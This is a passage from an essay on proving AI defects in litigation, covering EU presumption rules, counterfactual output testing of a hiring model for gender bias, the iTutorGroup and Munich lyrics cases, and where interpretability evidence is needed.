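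Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make a claim excessively difficult to prove. The directive then allows a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely to rely on a presumption that it exists, which the defendant can rebut. A well-controlled feature experiment might help show that a defect is likely, even if it would not prove the full mechanism. A developer might use similar experiments to rebut the presumption, and those experiments would need the same controls.

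The directive would not help the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination alone.

### When testing outputs is enough

The applicant's expert could test the hiring model without knowing how it works inside. Suppose the expert takes 500 real applications and makes a male and a female version of each, changing nothing else. The model accepts only the male version in 60 cases and only the female version in 10. If gender made no difference, the 70 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. A jury can follow this experiment, and the employer's expert can repeat it. The result also doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, feature labels or random seed.

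A simple version of this test has already worked in a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. A rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. A US federal agency alleged that the company's software rejected older applicants, and iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023. Stewart notes that patterns in the system's outputs were enough to reveal the discrimination.

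Copyright claimants can often rely on a model's outputs. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, after the models reproduced the words in response to simple prompts. Reciting a long and distinctive text is stronger evidence of memorization than a circuit diagram. In an injury case, experts can run the same version of the model on the same prompt many times and compare its outputs with those of a version that lacks the alleged defect.

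Output tests also have limits. Changing a name from male to female can also change what it suggests about age or social class, and someone rewriting an application may miss subtler signs of gender. A test of 500 applications could miss a rule that affects only applicants with a rare combination of qualifications. Finding a feature could help the expert choose which applications to test. If the feature responded to women's sports teams, for example, the expert could compare applications that mention women's teams with ones that mention men's teams. The court would then judge the results of that comparison rather than the feature.

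Internal evidence is more likely to be necessary when two explanations predict the same outputs but have different legal consequences. For example, a model's treatment of an applicant may involve two opposing paths, or a developer may say that a model wrote a passage from general knowledge of the genre. But different dictionaries and circuits are also most likely to support different explanations in these cases.

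A developer's own records could also be used to show that it had been warned of a problem. If a company monitored a feature labelled "gender bias", saw it activate repeatedly during hiring tests and did nothing, a claimant could use the records for this purpose without proving that the label was accurate. The claimant would only have to show that the company saw the warning and had reason to take it seriously.
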